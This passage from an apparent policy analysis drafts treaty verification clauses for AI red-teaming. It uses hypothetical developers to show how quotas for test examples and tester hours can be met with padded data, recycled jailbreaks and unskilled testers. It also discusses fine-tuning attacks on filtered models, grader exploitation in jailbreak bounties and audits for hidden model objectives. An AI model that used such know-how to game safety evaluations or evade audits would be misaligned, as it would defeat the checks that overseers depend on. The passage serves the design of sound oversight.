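If Birch later published its weights, it would lose the classifiers but perhaps not the benefit of the filtering. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes filtered models with 6.9 billion weights that resisted 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens about biological threats. By the earlier rule of thumb for computation, that attack takes about 9 chip-hours. It would take about 625 on a model with 500 billion weights, so testers could try it within the clause's limit of 1,000 chip-hours. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) suggests that filtering durably removes scientific knowledge but does not durably stop a model from trying to comply with harmful requests. Birch would probably keep its exemption for biology but lose it for cyberattacks, since it could hardly remove programming from its data.

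### Cedar meets every count with worthless work

Cedar declares exactly 2,000 examples and 500 hours. For each risk, it wrote two dangerous requests and two harmless ones, and a language model produced 25 wordings of each. Its five outside testers are students who paste in old jailbreaks from the internet, one every five minutes. A filter that recognises well-known attacks blocks those from both the students and the test office's software. In the evaluation, the model gave harmful answers to 44 dangerous requests and refused 47 harmless ones.

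The inspectors notice the repetition as soon as they read the examples, and the transcripts are plainly a waste of time. But every count is correct, so Cedar complies, even though an experienced attacker might break its model in an afternoon.

Padding like Cedar's also occurs in real safety data, whether or not anyone intends it. *Intent Laundering* (2026) found that over 45% of AdvBench, a well-known set of harmful requests, consisted of near-identical items. *STAR-1* collected 529,816 harmful requests and had 40,961 left after removing duplicates. The choice of testers can matter just as much. For one of the systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested, no participant in Anthropic's bounty programme found a jailbreak that got the system to answer every target question, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

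The drafters add a second clause:

> Examples count as one if the annex's software scores their similarity at 0.85 or higher. A tester's hours count only if their team has found the planted weakness in at least two of three practice models.

If the software recognises all the rewordings, Cedar now has 80 examples. If its students fail the practice test, it also has no hours, so it is clearly non-compliant.

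The similarity rule is easy to check if the annex names the exact software and version. It would give honest developers a little extra work. In a set of school mathematics problems that *Intent Laundering* used for comparison, 85% of the items counted as unique at this threshold, so a developer might need about 2,350 examples to end up with 2,000. However, Cedar can run the same software and keep rewording its examples until each pair scores 0.84. Inspectors must therefore still read examples, which means giving up some secrecy. A zero-knowledge proof of the kind in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* could confirm that Cedar met the original quotas without revealing any examples, but it would also keep the padding hidden.

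The practice models would take more time because the test office would have to keep replacing them. *AuditBench* (2026) cites an exercise in a related skill, in which three of four teams found an objective that researchers had hidden in a model. If a skilled team has a 75% chance with each practice model, it will find at least two of three weaknesses about 84% of the time, while a team with a 10% chance will do so about 3% of the time. So the test would wrongly exclude about one skilled team in six. A qualifying test should at least be familiar in China, whose standard, in CSET's translation, lets people label training data only after they pass an assessment.

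### Words that still need judgment

"Harmful answer" is the most important of these, because it affects both the red-teaming and the evaluation results. In Sharma and colleagues' exercise, the most successful participants mainly exploited the grading, for instance by getting very long answers that happened to include enough of the expected details. When two people on FAR.AI's team labelled the same answers, their agreement was 0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Graders from rival governments would probably agree less often.

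| Wording | What remains open | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| "Harmful answer" | Whether textbook chemistry counts as help with a weapon | A grader from each Party, then a third from an agreed country |
| "Harmless look-alike" | Whether the request is harmless and resembles a dangerous one | Inspectors who read the sample |
| "Listed risk" | Which risk an example or an hour of testing belongs to | The developer, subject to correction by inspectors |
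| "Outside testers" | Whether a firm that earns most of its income from the developer is independent | Joint test office |
| "Still works" | Whether a reworded jailbreak is the old one or a new one | Joint test office |
| "Any check that fails" | Whether a mismatch that persists is a fault or a fraud | Engineers from both Parties, then the governments |
| "Good reason to think" | What the developer knew about the danger before release | The two governments, after an expert panel publishes its reasons |
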